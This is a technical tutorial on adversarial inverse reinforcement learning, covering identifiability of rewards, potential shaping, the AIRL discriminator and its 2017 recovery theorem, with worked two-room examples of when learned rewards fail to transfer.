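# Recovering rewards with the AIRL discriminator: the theorem, its conditions and its failure under random transitions

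## Why demonstrations do not fix a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a record of an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Specifying the reward is often the hard part. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can easily show a machine how to walk or drive but would struggle to specify a reward for either.

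Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is one method for inferring a reward from demonstrations. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed training a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, then extracting an estimate of the reward from the classifier. They proved that under certain conditions the estimate equals the true reward up to a constant. The proof needs these conditions because demonstrations alone leave much of the reward undetermined.

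Researchers try to recover a reward instead of simply copying the expert because circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. Past choices are then a poor guide to future ones, so a forecaster has to know what people wanted.

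### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. A transition law T(s'|s,a) gives the probability of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s,a) gives the numerical reward for that step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, scales a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent seeks a policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

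In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown. An analyst can estimate the expert's policy π and the transition probabilities T by counting how often the expert chose each action in each state and where each action led. Cao and colleagues therefore study a version of the problem in which the analyst knows π and T exactly. More data cannot resolve any ambiguity about the reward that remains in this version.

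The example used throughout this argument has two rooms, A and B, and two buttons. From either room, button 1 leads to A and button 2 leads to B. The true reward is 1 for each step that starts in B and 0 for each step that starts in A, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

An agent that maximises reward exactly will press button 2 every time, so an observer learns very little about the reward from watching it. The reward in room B might be 1 more than in room A, or 1,000 more. It might even be zero everywhere, since every policy would then be optimal. More generally, as Cao and colleagues note, an analyst can assign any positive reward to the action the expert takes in each state and zero to all the others, and this reward will fit the demonstrations perfectly. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an optimal controller's behaviour reveals the objective function it minimises, and Stuart Russell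 described the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour as ill-posed in 1998.

### An expert who sometimes errs

The usual way forward is to change the model of the expert. In the entropy-regularised problem the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + H(π(·|s)), where H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy in the current state, a quantity that grows as the policy spreads its choices more evenly. Gleave and Toyer explain the bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which suits human demonstrators. (Cao and colleagues put a weight λ on the entropy; the formulas below take λ = 1.)

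Write V*(s) for the best value the agent can reach from state s, and

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')]

for the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards, where E averages over the next state s' under T(·|s,a). In state s the agent has to choose probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σ q(a) Q*(s,a) − Σ q(a) log q(a)

and sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(a) equal to a common multiplier gives Q*(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 = constant, so q(a) is proportional to exp Q*(s,a). Putting this back into the objective gives the soft Bellman equations:

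V*(s) = log Σ exp Q*(s,a), with the sum over actions

π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a) − V*(s)) = exp A*(s,a)

The difference A* = Q* − V* is the soft advantage, and π* is the soft-optimal policy. "Soft" refers to the log of summed exponentials, which smoothly approximates the maximum. The equations have only one solution, as Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Changing every Q-value by at most d changes the log-sum-exp by at most d, so one update reduces the distance between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous value. Since an update leaves a solution unchanged, there cannot be two different solutions.

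In the two rooms the same moves are open from A and from B, so V*(B) is exactly V*(A) + 1. Pressing button 2 is then worth 0.9 more than pressing button 1, and the expert presses it with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9), about 0.71. If room B paid 2, the figure would be 0.86. The rate of mistakes thus carries information about the stakes, which the flawless expert's behaviour did not. In general

log π*(a|s) − log π*(b|s) = Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b),

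so the action probabilities in a state reveal every gap between Q-values in that state.

All of this extra information depends on an assumption about where mistakes come from. Econometricians derive the same equations from a different model, in which the agent never errs but each action's payoff includes a private random shock with a Gumbel distribution. Kang proves that the two models give identical behaviour, so they cannot be distinguished using records of states and actions. If an expert's errors followed some other pattern, the equations would still yield a set of "gaps", but the values would be wrong.

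### Potential shaping

A gap in Q* mixes what an action pays now with what it leads to later, and nothing so far separates the two. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described the resulting freedom. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a learning agent along, and asked which additions are safe. Their answer was potential shaping: pick any function Φ of the state and replace the reward by

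r̂(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs. The agent gains γΦ(s') on arriving in s' and loses Φ(s') one step later, and the extra factor of γ that discounts the later loss makes the two amounts equal. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no action can change it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may change the optimal policy unless more is known about the decision process.

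The same holds for the soft-optimal policy, and the proof takes a few lines. Averaged over the next state, the shaped reward is r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). Try Q̂(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Lowering all the Q-values in a state by Φ lowers their log-sum-exp by Φ as well, so V̂(s') = V*(s') − Φ(s'). Then

r̂(s,a) + γE[V̂(s')] = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γE[V*(s')] − γE[Φ(s')] = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s).

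The right-hand side is Q̂(s,a), so Q̂ satisfies the soft Bellman equations for r̂, and they have no other solution. Since Q̂ and V̂ have both dropped by Φ(s), the advantage is what it was before, and so is the policy. (Kang presents this proof with the opposite sign for Φ.)

### One reward for every value function

Shaping might have been one source of ambiguity among several. For a soft-optimal expert under a fixed transition law it is the only one, and Cao and colleagues put this in a very usable form as their Theorem 1. Take a policy π̄ that gives every action some probability, and take any function v of the state whatsoever. Then exactly one reward has π̄ as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function:

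r(s,a) = log π̄(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

For a given policy π̄ and function v, at most one reward can make π̄ optimal with v as its soft value function, because solving log π* = r + γE[V*(s')] − V* for r gives only r(s,a) = log π̄(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]. Adding γE[v(s')] to both sides leaves log π̄(a|s) + v(s) on the right. Exponentiating and summing over actions then gives exp v(s), since the probabilities sum to one, so v satisfies the soft Bellman equation and this reward works. Cao and colleagues use Jensen's inequality instead, but the uniqueness argument above is enough. If two functions v and w give two rewards for the same policy, those rewards differ by potential shaping with Φ = w − v.

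Some rewards that pass this test look absurd. In the two rooms, if v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10, the formula gives a reward of 8.76 for leaving B and 0.66 for staying there. The expert still stays in B 71% of the time because, under this reward, being in B is worth 10 and being in A is worth 0.

With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so n remain free, one per state. In the two-room example, the reward has four numbers and we observe two independent probabilities, which leaves two unknowns. One of the n free directions is harmless, because a constant Φ only adds a constant to the reward, but the other n − 1 are a problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones,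 where the reward can also be changed on events that have zero probability under the expert.

Economists had the essential result much earlier. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) analysed a two-period model in which an agent picks among a finite set of alternatives and random shocks affect its preferences. Suppose the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the agent's preferences for one reference alternative. Exactly one set of utilities for the other alternatives then fits the data. If the analyst fixes those items differently, other utilities fit the same data equally well. Preferences for the reference alternative amount to one number per state in each period, which is the same kind of freedom as the function v. Magnac and Thesmar do not discuss potentials; Kang restates their result in those terms and credits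 them with it. They also mention Charles Manski's observation that any dynamic model of this kind has a static counterpart, with a discount factor of zero, that fits the data just as well. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, this corresponds to setting v = 0. The reward is then log π̄(a|s), and the agent behaves as if only the immediate reward mattered.

### When the transition law changes

Someone who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment can use any of the candidate rewards.

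With v = 0 again, the learned reward is the soft advantage itself, A*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')] − V*(s), which is the true reward after shaping by V*. In the two rooms, this reward is −0.34 for button 2 and −1.24 for button 1, whichever room the agent is in. If someone rewires the buttons so that button 1 leads to B and button 2 to A, an expert with the true reward would switch to button 1 and still be in B 71% of the time. An agent trained on the learned reward keeps pressing button 2 with probability 0.71, so it is in A 71% of the time. Its average true reward per step is 0.29, compared with 0.71 for the expert.

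Changing the transitions in other environments would give the same outcome. When the reward is log π̄(a|s), a value of zero in every state solves the soft Bellman equation under any transition law, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. The soft-optimal policy is therefore always π̄. The analyst has recovered the expert's action probabilities, expressed as a reward. Fu and colleagues call the advantage an "entangled" reward for this reason, and report that in several of their experiments it only encouraged mimicry.

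They also give the general argument. With deterministic transitions, where T(s,a) is simply the next state, a shaped reward written as a function of state and action is

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s).

The reward r̂ now depends on the old transition law T. If the law changes to T', shaping would require the term γΦ(T'(s,a)), but r̂ still contains γΦ(T(s,a)). The difference between these terms depends on the action, so in general r̂ is no longer a shaped version of r.

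This does not contradict Ng and colleagues' result that shaping is safe under every transition law. Their shaped reward takes the next state s' as an argument, so the bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches under the new law. Fu and colleagues state the danger for shaped rewards generally, but their worked example uses a state-action reward, and the argument holds for rewards of that form. Giving the learner s' as an input does not solve the problem by itself, because the demonstrations contain only next states that the old law produces and do not constrain the reward for any others.

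A reward inferred from demonstrations can even be the negative of the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a process with two states in which the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Under one of the transition laws they use for training, the agent lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. The expert therefore picks evenly between its actions, and the negative of the true reward explains this behaviour without error. They then switch to a law under which state 0 always leads to state 1, and in state 1 one action leaves and the other stays. Solving the soft Bellman equations with γ = 0.9 shows that an agent with the true reward leaves state 1 with probability 0.34, while an agent with the negative reward leaves with probability 0.64.

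Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in earlier work that exact transfer to a full-dimensional set of transition laws, roughly one in which all the probabilities can vary a little, is possible only if the analyst knows the reward up to a constant. Changing the discount factor γ can also prevent transfer, because γ appears in the shaping term. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that demonstrations cannot guarantee transfer from one discount factor to another if they leave the reward ambiguous up to potential shaping.

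There are two broad ways to get closer to the true reward. One is to watch the same expert under a second, sufficiently different transition law. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose such laws when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The other is to assume something about the form of the reward, for instance that it depends on the state but not the action. Fu, Luo and Levine took the second approach and gave their classifier a separate term to absorb the potential.

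## How the AIRL discriminator was built, 2016 to 2017

AIRL's classifier comes from generative adversarial networks, a technique that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 for producing realistic images and other data. Two models train together. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator D(x) estimates the probability that a sample x is real data and not the generator's work. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of real and generated samples, in equal numbers. The discriminator's loss at x is then proportional to −p(x) log D(x) − q(x) log(1 − D(x)), and setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

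D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. The two are in equilibrium only when q = p, and D is then 1/2 everywhere.

### Imitation without a reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied this technique to demonstrations. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods are slow because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon questioned whether this was necessary when the goal is only to copy the expert. They proved that inferring an unrestricted reward and then optimising it produces a policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert, meaning the same discounted frequency of every state-action pair. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so a learner can copy the expert by matching this measure directly, without inferring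 a reward.

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the policy is the generator and each sample is a state-action pair. Training reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures, which is zero only when the two are equal. On the larger simulated-robot tasks, the learned policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

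GAIL's discriminator, however, contains no reward. Here D is the probability that the expert produced the sample, as in AIRL (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round). Kang points out that the best discriminator's log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), equal the log of the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's. The log-odds therefore measure the learner's remaining errors, and once the learner matches the expert they are zero for every state and action, whatever the expert's reward.

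### A discriminator over whole trajectories

Five months later Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, described a discriminator from which the reward can be recovered. The probability of an image generator's output usually cannot be computed, but the probability of a policy's output can, because a policy consists of action probabilities. The density q in the formula for D is therefore known, so the discriminator only has to learn p.

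For p they used the maximum-entropy model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. A trajectory τ is a whole sequence of states and actions, and in this model its probability grows exponentially with its total reward R(τ). With deterministic transitions, p(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp R over all possible trajectories. Writing f(τ) for R(τ) − log Z gives

D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)),

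where π(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the current policy. The change to an ordinary classifier is small. Such a classifier computes a number and passes it through a sigmoid function to get a probability, and the new version subtracts log π(τ) from the number first. The best f is now log p(τ) whatever the policy happens to be, and Finn and colleagues suggested that this independence might make training more stable.

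They also proved that the construction is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing algorithm for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The obstacle in that problem is computing Z, because summing over every trajectory is infeasible in a large environment. Guided cost learning estimates Z from a policy's trajectories, reweighted to correct for how likely the policy was to produce each one, and keeps training the policy to produce trajectories with high reward. In the adversarial version, the value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is this reweighted estimate. At that value, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward's parameters equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective, provided the weights are held constant when differentiating. The generator's loss is the expected cost minus the policy's entropy, plus a constant.

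If the policy's probabilities are available, one could instead fit the policy to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood. This is behavioural cloning, and Finn and colleagues give two reasons why it often works poorly. A small mistake takes the agent into states that the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes further mistakes. Also, a model too simple to represent everything the expert does spreads its probability over the expert's good behaviours and the gaps between them.

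### From trajectories to single transitions

Finn and colleagues gave only the theory. Fu and colleagues implemented the trajectory discriminator and found that it learned very poorly. They blamed the high variance of estimates based on whole trajectories and observed that such a discriminator easily overfits and gives the policy a poor signal.

The two rooms show where the variance comes from. Suppose the learner presses each button half the time, while the expert presses button 2 with probability 0.71. A single press is weak evidence about who made it, because button 2 multiplies the odds in favour of the expert by only 1.42 and button 1 multiplies them by 0.58. Over 100 presses by the expert, these factors compound to log-odds that average 9.2, or nearly 10,000 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 4. Two ordinary expert trajectories can therefore differ in their odds by a factor of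 60. The policy would receive one such number for all 100 presses, with no indication of which ones to change.

Fu and colleagues therefore classified single transitions. Suppose the trajectory's score is a sum of scores f(s,a,s'), one per step. The trajectory's probability under the expert model and its probability under the policy both contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio. As Kang writes it out, the log-odds are then

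log D(τ) − log(1 − D(τ)) = Σ [f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s)] + constant,

with the sum over the steps of the trajectory. AIRL keeps one term of the sum and uses it as the log-odds for one transition. Exponentiating gives D/(1 − D) = exp f / π(a|s), and solving for D gives

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)).

Dividing by π(a|s) matters because a transition may turn up often in the learner's data only because the learner already likes that action.

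Kang warns against reading this step as a derivation of the correct classifier for one transition. The correct classifier has to account for every history that could lead to the transition, and Kang calls AIRL's version a local surrogate. The difference is easy to work out. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the shares of time that the expert and the learner spend in state s, and π_E the expert's policy. The best discriminator has odds d_E(s)π_E(a|s) / (d_π(s)π(a|s)). Setting these equal to exp f / π(a|s) gives

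f = log π_E(a|s) + log [d_E(s) / d_π(s)].

The last term depends on the current policy, so the move to single transitions loses the independence that Finn and colleagues had hoped would stabilise training. That independence returns only once the learner visits each state as often as the expert does.

### The training loop

The policy trains on the discriminator's log-odds. Since 1 − D = π(a|s) / (exp f + π(a|s)), the denominators cancel and the reward for a transition is

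log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s).

Averaged over the policy's own actions, −log π(a|s) is the entropy H(π(·|s)). The policy therefore maximises the expected sum of f plus entropy, which is the entropy-regularised problem that defines the soft-optimal expert, with f as the reward. Gleave and Toyer note that the two parts, log D and −log(1 − D), are both standard objectives for training a generator and have the same fixed point, so adding them is reasonable. (The background section of the 2017 paper prints this reward with its sign reversed for trajectories. The algorithm and the appendix have the sign given here.)

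Training then runs as follows:

1. Collect the expert's trajectories, and start with an arbitrary policy and an arbitrary score f.
2. Run the current policy in the environment and record its transitions.
3. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to label the expert's transitions 1 and the policy's transitions 0. Only the parameters of f change, and the formula takes π(a|s) directly from the policy.
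4. Compute the reward f − log π for the policy's transitions.
5. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method, then return to step 2.

For robot simulations, Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Ho and Ermon had used the same method for GAIL. For small problems with a table of states, Fu and colleagues used soft value iteration, which applies the soft Bellman equations repeatedly. AIRL needs fresh behaviour from every new policy, so it cannot work from a fixed log of demonstrations alone. Kang considers this a serious limitation because only a log is available in many applications, such as studying physicians' treatment decisions.

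### What the score equals at the optimum

At the exact optimum the policy equals the expert's policy π_E, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 on every possible transition. In the formula for D, an output of 1/2 means that exp f equals π(a|s). Therefore

f(s,a,s') = log π_E(a|s) = A*(s,a),

where the last step holds because the expert is soft-optimal.

GAIL's discriminator is also 1/2 everywhere at its optimum. Its log-odds are the output of a single network, so that output is zero. AIRL's log-odds are f − log π, with the policy's term subtracted explicitly, so f can remain nonzero when the log-odds are zero.

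Kang points out that the identity assumes both that the policy has matched the expert's and that the network for f is flexible enough to represent the best discriminator. Kang also observes that A* adds no new information, because it is the log of the expert's action probabilities, which econometricians have estimated directly from observed choices since work by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller in 1993. The adversarial game may be a better way to obtain a good policy in a large environment, but it is not needed to define the advantage. AIRL's remaining contribution is a way to divide the advantage into a reward and a value function.

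### Splitting the score

That division matters because the advantage, as the rewired rooms showed, transfers badly. Restricting f to a function of the current state would remove the dependence on the expert's actions, but it would also break the discriminator. At the optimum f has to equal log π_E(a|s), which differs from one action to another. As Gleave and Toyer stress, the score needs the action or the next state as an input even when the true reward depends on neither. Fu and colleagues reconciled the two demands by giving f an internal structure:

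f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g is the reward term, and h is a second learned function of the state that plays the role of Φ in potential shaping. The discriminator and the training loop stay the same. After training, the user keeps g and discards h.

With deterministic transitions and a state-only reward, the advantage has exactly this form, A*(s,a) = r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s), with g = r and h = V*. In the two rooms, the soft values are V*(A) = 12.41 and V*(B) = 13.41. The advantage of staying in B is 1 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 13.41 = −0.34, and the advantage of moving from A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.34. Both equal log 0.71, the log-probability of pressing button 2. Although these advantages are equal, g is still 1 in B and 0 in A, because the h terms offset the difference in reward.

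Fu and colleagues' general formula also allows g to depend on the action. The split of f into g and h is then arbitrary, because every h has a matching g, just as every value function had a matching reward. Fu and colleagues proved that if g depends only on the state, the split is unique up to constants under certain conditions on the transitions. One condition is that the transitions are deterministic. If the same action can lead to several next states, f generally varies with the outcome, while A* does not.

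### Limits of the derivation

Even with deterministic transitions, the argument that AIRL performs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has gaps. Fu and colleagues left out discounting for simplicity. Gleave and Toyer point out that the AIRL and maximum-entropy objectives agree only in undiscounted problems, yet people routinely apply AIRL to discounted ones. Discounting undermines the claim that the training steps toward the optimum increase the likelihood of the demonstrations. It does not affect the identity f = A*, because the algebra that leads from D = 1/2 to f = log π_E never uses γ, and a policy is soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities at any discount factor.

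Dropping the discount also causes a problem with how episodes end. The discriminator's loss is a plain sum over time steps, which would usually diverge over an infinite horizon. Gleave and Toyer therefore assume that every episode eventually reaches an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves. The training data stop just before that state, so the discriminator cannot learn a reward for it, and many implementations of inverse reinforcement learning in effect set that reward to zero. If the network's design also forces all other rewards to be positive, the agent will try to prolong the episode regardless of what the expert did. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues that a fixed positive reward for every step before the end is enough to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, seem competent. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of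 fixed length.

A further gap concerns the gradient. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning changes f in the direction

E_expert[∇f] − E_f[∇f],

where the second average is over the behaviour of a policy that is soft-optimal for f. Differentiating AIRL's discriminator objective gives

E_expert[(1 − D)∇f] − E_π[D∇f],

where the second average is over the behaviour of the current policy. The two directions agree if D is 1/2 on every transition and the current policy is soft-optimal for f. Gleave and Toyer prove the match in precisely this case: f is already the soft advantage of some reward, and the policy is already soft-optimal for that reward. The policy's probabilities are then exp f, and D comes out as 1/2 by arithmetic, even if the learner still behaves quite unlike the expert. Kang reaches a similar conclusion by treating the gradient as a reweighted average. The match requires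 the learner's reweighted transitions to have the distribution that the maximum-entropy model predicts, and the mixture of expert and learner data to have the composition that f implies. Partway through training, neither holds in general.

Gleave and Toyer present their result as intuition for why AIRL often works, not as a proof that it converges, because nothing guarantees that f is a soft advantage at any point during training. Kang also points to the known problems of adversarial training, which can cycle without converging or settle at a poor solution.

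Stopping early can leave g far from the true reward, even in the two rooms. Suppose each round trains the discriminator and then the policy to completion, with unlimited data, and the learner starts by pressing both buttons equally often. It spends half its time in B, while the expert spends 71% of its time there. The term log [d_E(s)/d_π(s)] therefore adds 0.35 to the score in B and subtracts 0.55 in A, and these amounts end up in g. After the first round, g puts the reward in B 1.9 above the reward in A, when the true gap is 1. A policy trained on that reward presses button 2 with probability 0.85 and visits B too often, so the next round gives a gap of only 0.19. The two rounds after that give 1.73 and 0.34. The estimates converge on 1, but the error changes sign and shrinks by only a tenth each round. Smaller policy updates would make the swings smaller, but g would still be wrong until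 the learner visited the two rooms as often as the expert does.

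## The 2017 recovery theorem and its conditions

At the exact optimum, the AIRL score equals the expert's soft advantage. What remains is to divide that advantage into a reward and a value function. In their Theorem C.1, Fu and colleagues give conditions under which only one division is possible, up to constants:

1. The expert is soft-optimal for a reward r(s) that depends only on the current state.
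2. The score has the form f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g and h are functions of the state alone.
3. Transitions are deterministic.
4. The transitions satisfy decomposability, a condition on which states the agent can reach from a common starting point.
5. Training has reached the exact optimum.

Then, in every state,

g(s) = r(s) + constant and h(s) = V*(s) + constant.

Gleave and Toyer add that γ must be greater than zero. An agent with γ = 0 ignores future rewards, and a state-only reward is the same for every action in a given state, so the agent chooses at random and its behaviour contains no information about r.

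The transitions are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can reach both of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the two rooms, an agent in A can reach A with button 1 and B with button 2, so A and B are linked and the transitions are decomposable.

Decomposability is different from ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Fu and colleagues point out that an ergodic process becomes decomposable if every state also has an action that stays put. This action links each state to all the states one step away, and chains of these links connect all the states in the process.

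### The proof

The proof takes only a few lines in the version that Kang gives, which also determines the constants. With deterministic transitions and a state-only reward, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s). At the exact optimum the score equals it, so on every possible transition

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s).

Write Δ = h − V* and δ = g − r for the errors in the two learned functions. Substituting h = V* + Δ and g = r + δ and cancelling the common terms leaves

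δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0.

Now suppose that the agent can reach both x and y from s. The equation holds with s' = x and also with s' = y, while δ(s) − Δ(s) is the same in both cases. Therefore γΔ(x) = γΔ(y), and since γ is not zero, Δ(x) = Δ(y). Any two linked states have the same Δ, and under decomposability all states are linked, so Δ equals some constant c everywhere. The equation becomes δ(s) − c + γc = 0, which gives

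h(s) = V*(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

c can take any value, but it determines both constants. The two are consistent because an extra reward of (1 − γ)c on every step, discounted and summed forever, adds up to c.

### Solving for the reward in the two rooms

Take the two rooms again with r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1, but lower the discount factor to 0.5. The same moves are open from both rooms, so V*(B) = V*(A) + 1. The soft Bellman equation for room A is then

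V*(A) = log(exp(0.5V*(A)) + exp(0.5V*(A) + 0.5)) = 0.5V*(A) + log(1 + e^0.5).

Its solution is V*(A) = 1.948, so V*(B) = 2.948. From either room the expert goes to B with probability 0.622 and to A with probability 0.378. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.474 and −0.974.

An analyst who knows only the log-probabilities and γ can set the score equal to them and write one equation per transition:

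- A to A: g(A) + 0.5h(A) − h(A) = −0.974
- A to B: g(A) + 0.5h(B) − h(A) = −0.474
- B to A: g(B) + 0.5h(A) − h(B) = −0.974
- B to B: g(B) + 0.5h(B) − h(B) = −0.474

Subtracting the A-to-A equation from the A-to-B equation gives 0.5(h(B) − h(A)) = 0.5, so h is 1 higher in B than in A. Subtracting the A-to-A equation from the B-to-B equation gives g(B) − g(A) − 0.5(h(B) − h(A)) = 0.5, so g(B) − g(A) = 1, which is exactly the true reward gap. The equations don't determine the levels of g and h. Setting h(A) = 0 gives h(B) = 1, g(A) = −0.974 and g(B) = 0.026. In this case c = −1.948, and g differs from the true reward in both rooms by (1 − γ)c = 0.5 × (−1.948) = −0.974.

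The B-to-A equation is a consistency check. Subtracting it from the B-to-B equation gives h(B) − h(A) = 1 a second time. If the expert went to B with probability 0.622 from A but 0.8 from B, the two calculations would disagree, and no state-only reward could explain the behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove a general form of this test. A state-only reward exists if and only if a single function v satisfies

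log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b])

for every state and every pair of actions. There are usually many more equations than states, so most policies fail. For those cases they suggest choosing v by least squares, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

The same method works in larger deterministic processes. For two states that the agent can reach from s in one step, the gap in h is the log-odds of the two actions in s, divided by γ. Adding these gaps along a chain of links gives h everywhere, up to a constant, and the score equation then gives g. With finite data, the estimation errors also add up along the chain. A soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability, but a link may depend on an action that the expert takes only once in 10,000 visits. The analyst would then need many times 10,000 visits to estimate the log-odds well.

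The calculation also needs the expert's discount factor and the weight λ that the expert puts on entropy, neither of which the demonstrations supply. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 in the two rooms when the expert uses 0.5, the equations still have a solution and the discriminator is still 1/2 everywhere, but the reward gap comes out as 0.56. In general, an assumed discount factor γ̂ gives g = r + (γ/γ̂ − 1)V* + constant, so the recovered reward includes part of the value function. Assuming an entropy weight of 1 gives r/λ, which differs from the true reward only in scale.

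### Rewards that depend on the action

If g may depend on the action as well as the state, the split is arbitrary. For any function h, the analyst can set

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(T(s,a)) + h(s),

where T(s,a) is the next state. This is Cao and colleagues' reward formula with h in place of v. Here are three of the possible answers in the two rooms with γ = 0.5:

| h(A), h(B) | g in A, button 1 | g in A, button 2 | g in B, button 1 | g in B, button 2 |
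|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.948, 2.948 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.974 | −0.474 |
| 0, 2 | −0.974 | −1.474 | 1.026 | 0.526 |

All three fit the demonstrations perfectly. With h(B) = 2, the reward for pressing button 2 is lower than for button 1 in both rooms, although the expert prefers button 2. The two buttons in a room have equal rewards only when h(B) − h(A) = 1, so requiring that g not depend on the action leaves only the true reward plus a constant.

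Without that requirement, AIRL recovers the reward only up to potential shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar limit for ordinary advantage functions, which have no entropy term. If the reward may also depend on the next state, S'-redistribution adds further ambiguity. An S'-redistribution is any change to the reward that leaves its expected value the same for each state and action.

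Restricting g helps only if the true reward is state-only. Suppose an expert gets a reward of 0.5 each time it presses button 2 and does not care which room it is in. Both rooms are equally valuable to this expert, so in each it presses button 2 with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.622, exactly as the expert who likes room B does. If AIRL were run with a state-only g, g would be 1 higher in room B than in room A, and the consistency check would pass. The error would show only if someone rewired the buttons. The expert would then keep pressing button 2 and mostly end up in A, while an agent trained on g would switch to button 1.

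If the reward may depend on the action, the analyst needs additional information to recover it. Kang notes that when transitions are deterministic, knowing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is enough to recover the rewards of all the other actions from AIRL's advantage. Magnac and Thesmar took this approach in econometrics, and econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries* describes AIRL-Het, a variant of AIRL that uses such anchors.

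### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would still work after the environment changed. They call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of transition laws, if both rewards give the same optimal policy under every law in the set. A reward that equals the true one plus a constant is disentangled for all transition laws, provided the agent cannot change how long it collects the constant.

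Theorem 5.1 of the 2017 AIRL paper applies to any inverse reinforcement learning method, not just AIRL. It states that if transitions are decomposable and a state-only reward reproduces the expert's policy, then that reward is disentangled for all transition laws. The proof is sound for deterministic transitions but has a gap when transitions are random.

Theorem 5.2 is a converse: a reward disentangled for all transition laws must be state-only. Fu and colleagues support it with an example that has three states, S, A and B, and no discounting. In S, action a leads to A and b leads to B. From A and B, the agent can only return to S. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, so the best plan is to choose action a every time.

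Shaping this reward with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1 delivers it one step earlier. The agent now receives 1 for taking action a in S, −1 for taking action b, and nothing for returning. The best plan is unchanged. Suppose the environment then changes so that action a leads to B and action b leads to A. An agent trained on the shaped reward still chooses a, so it visits B and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

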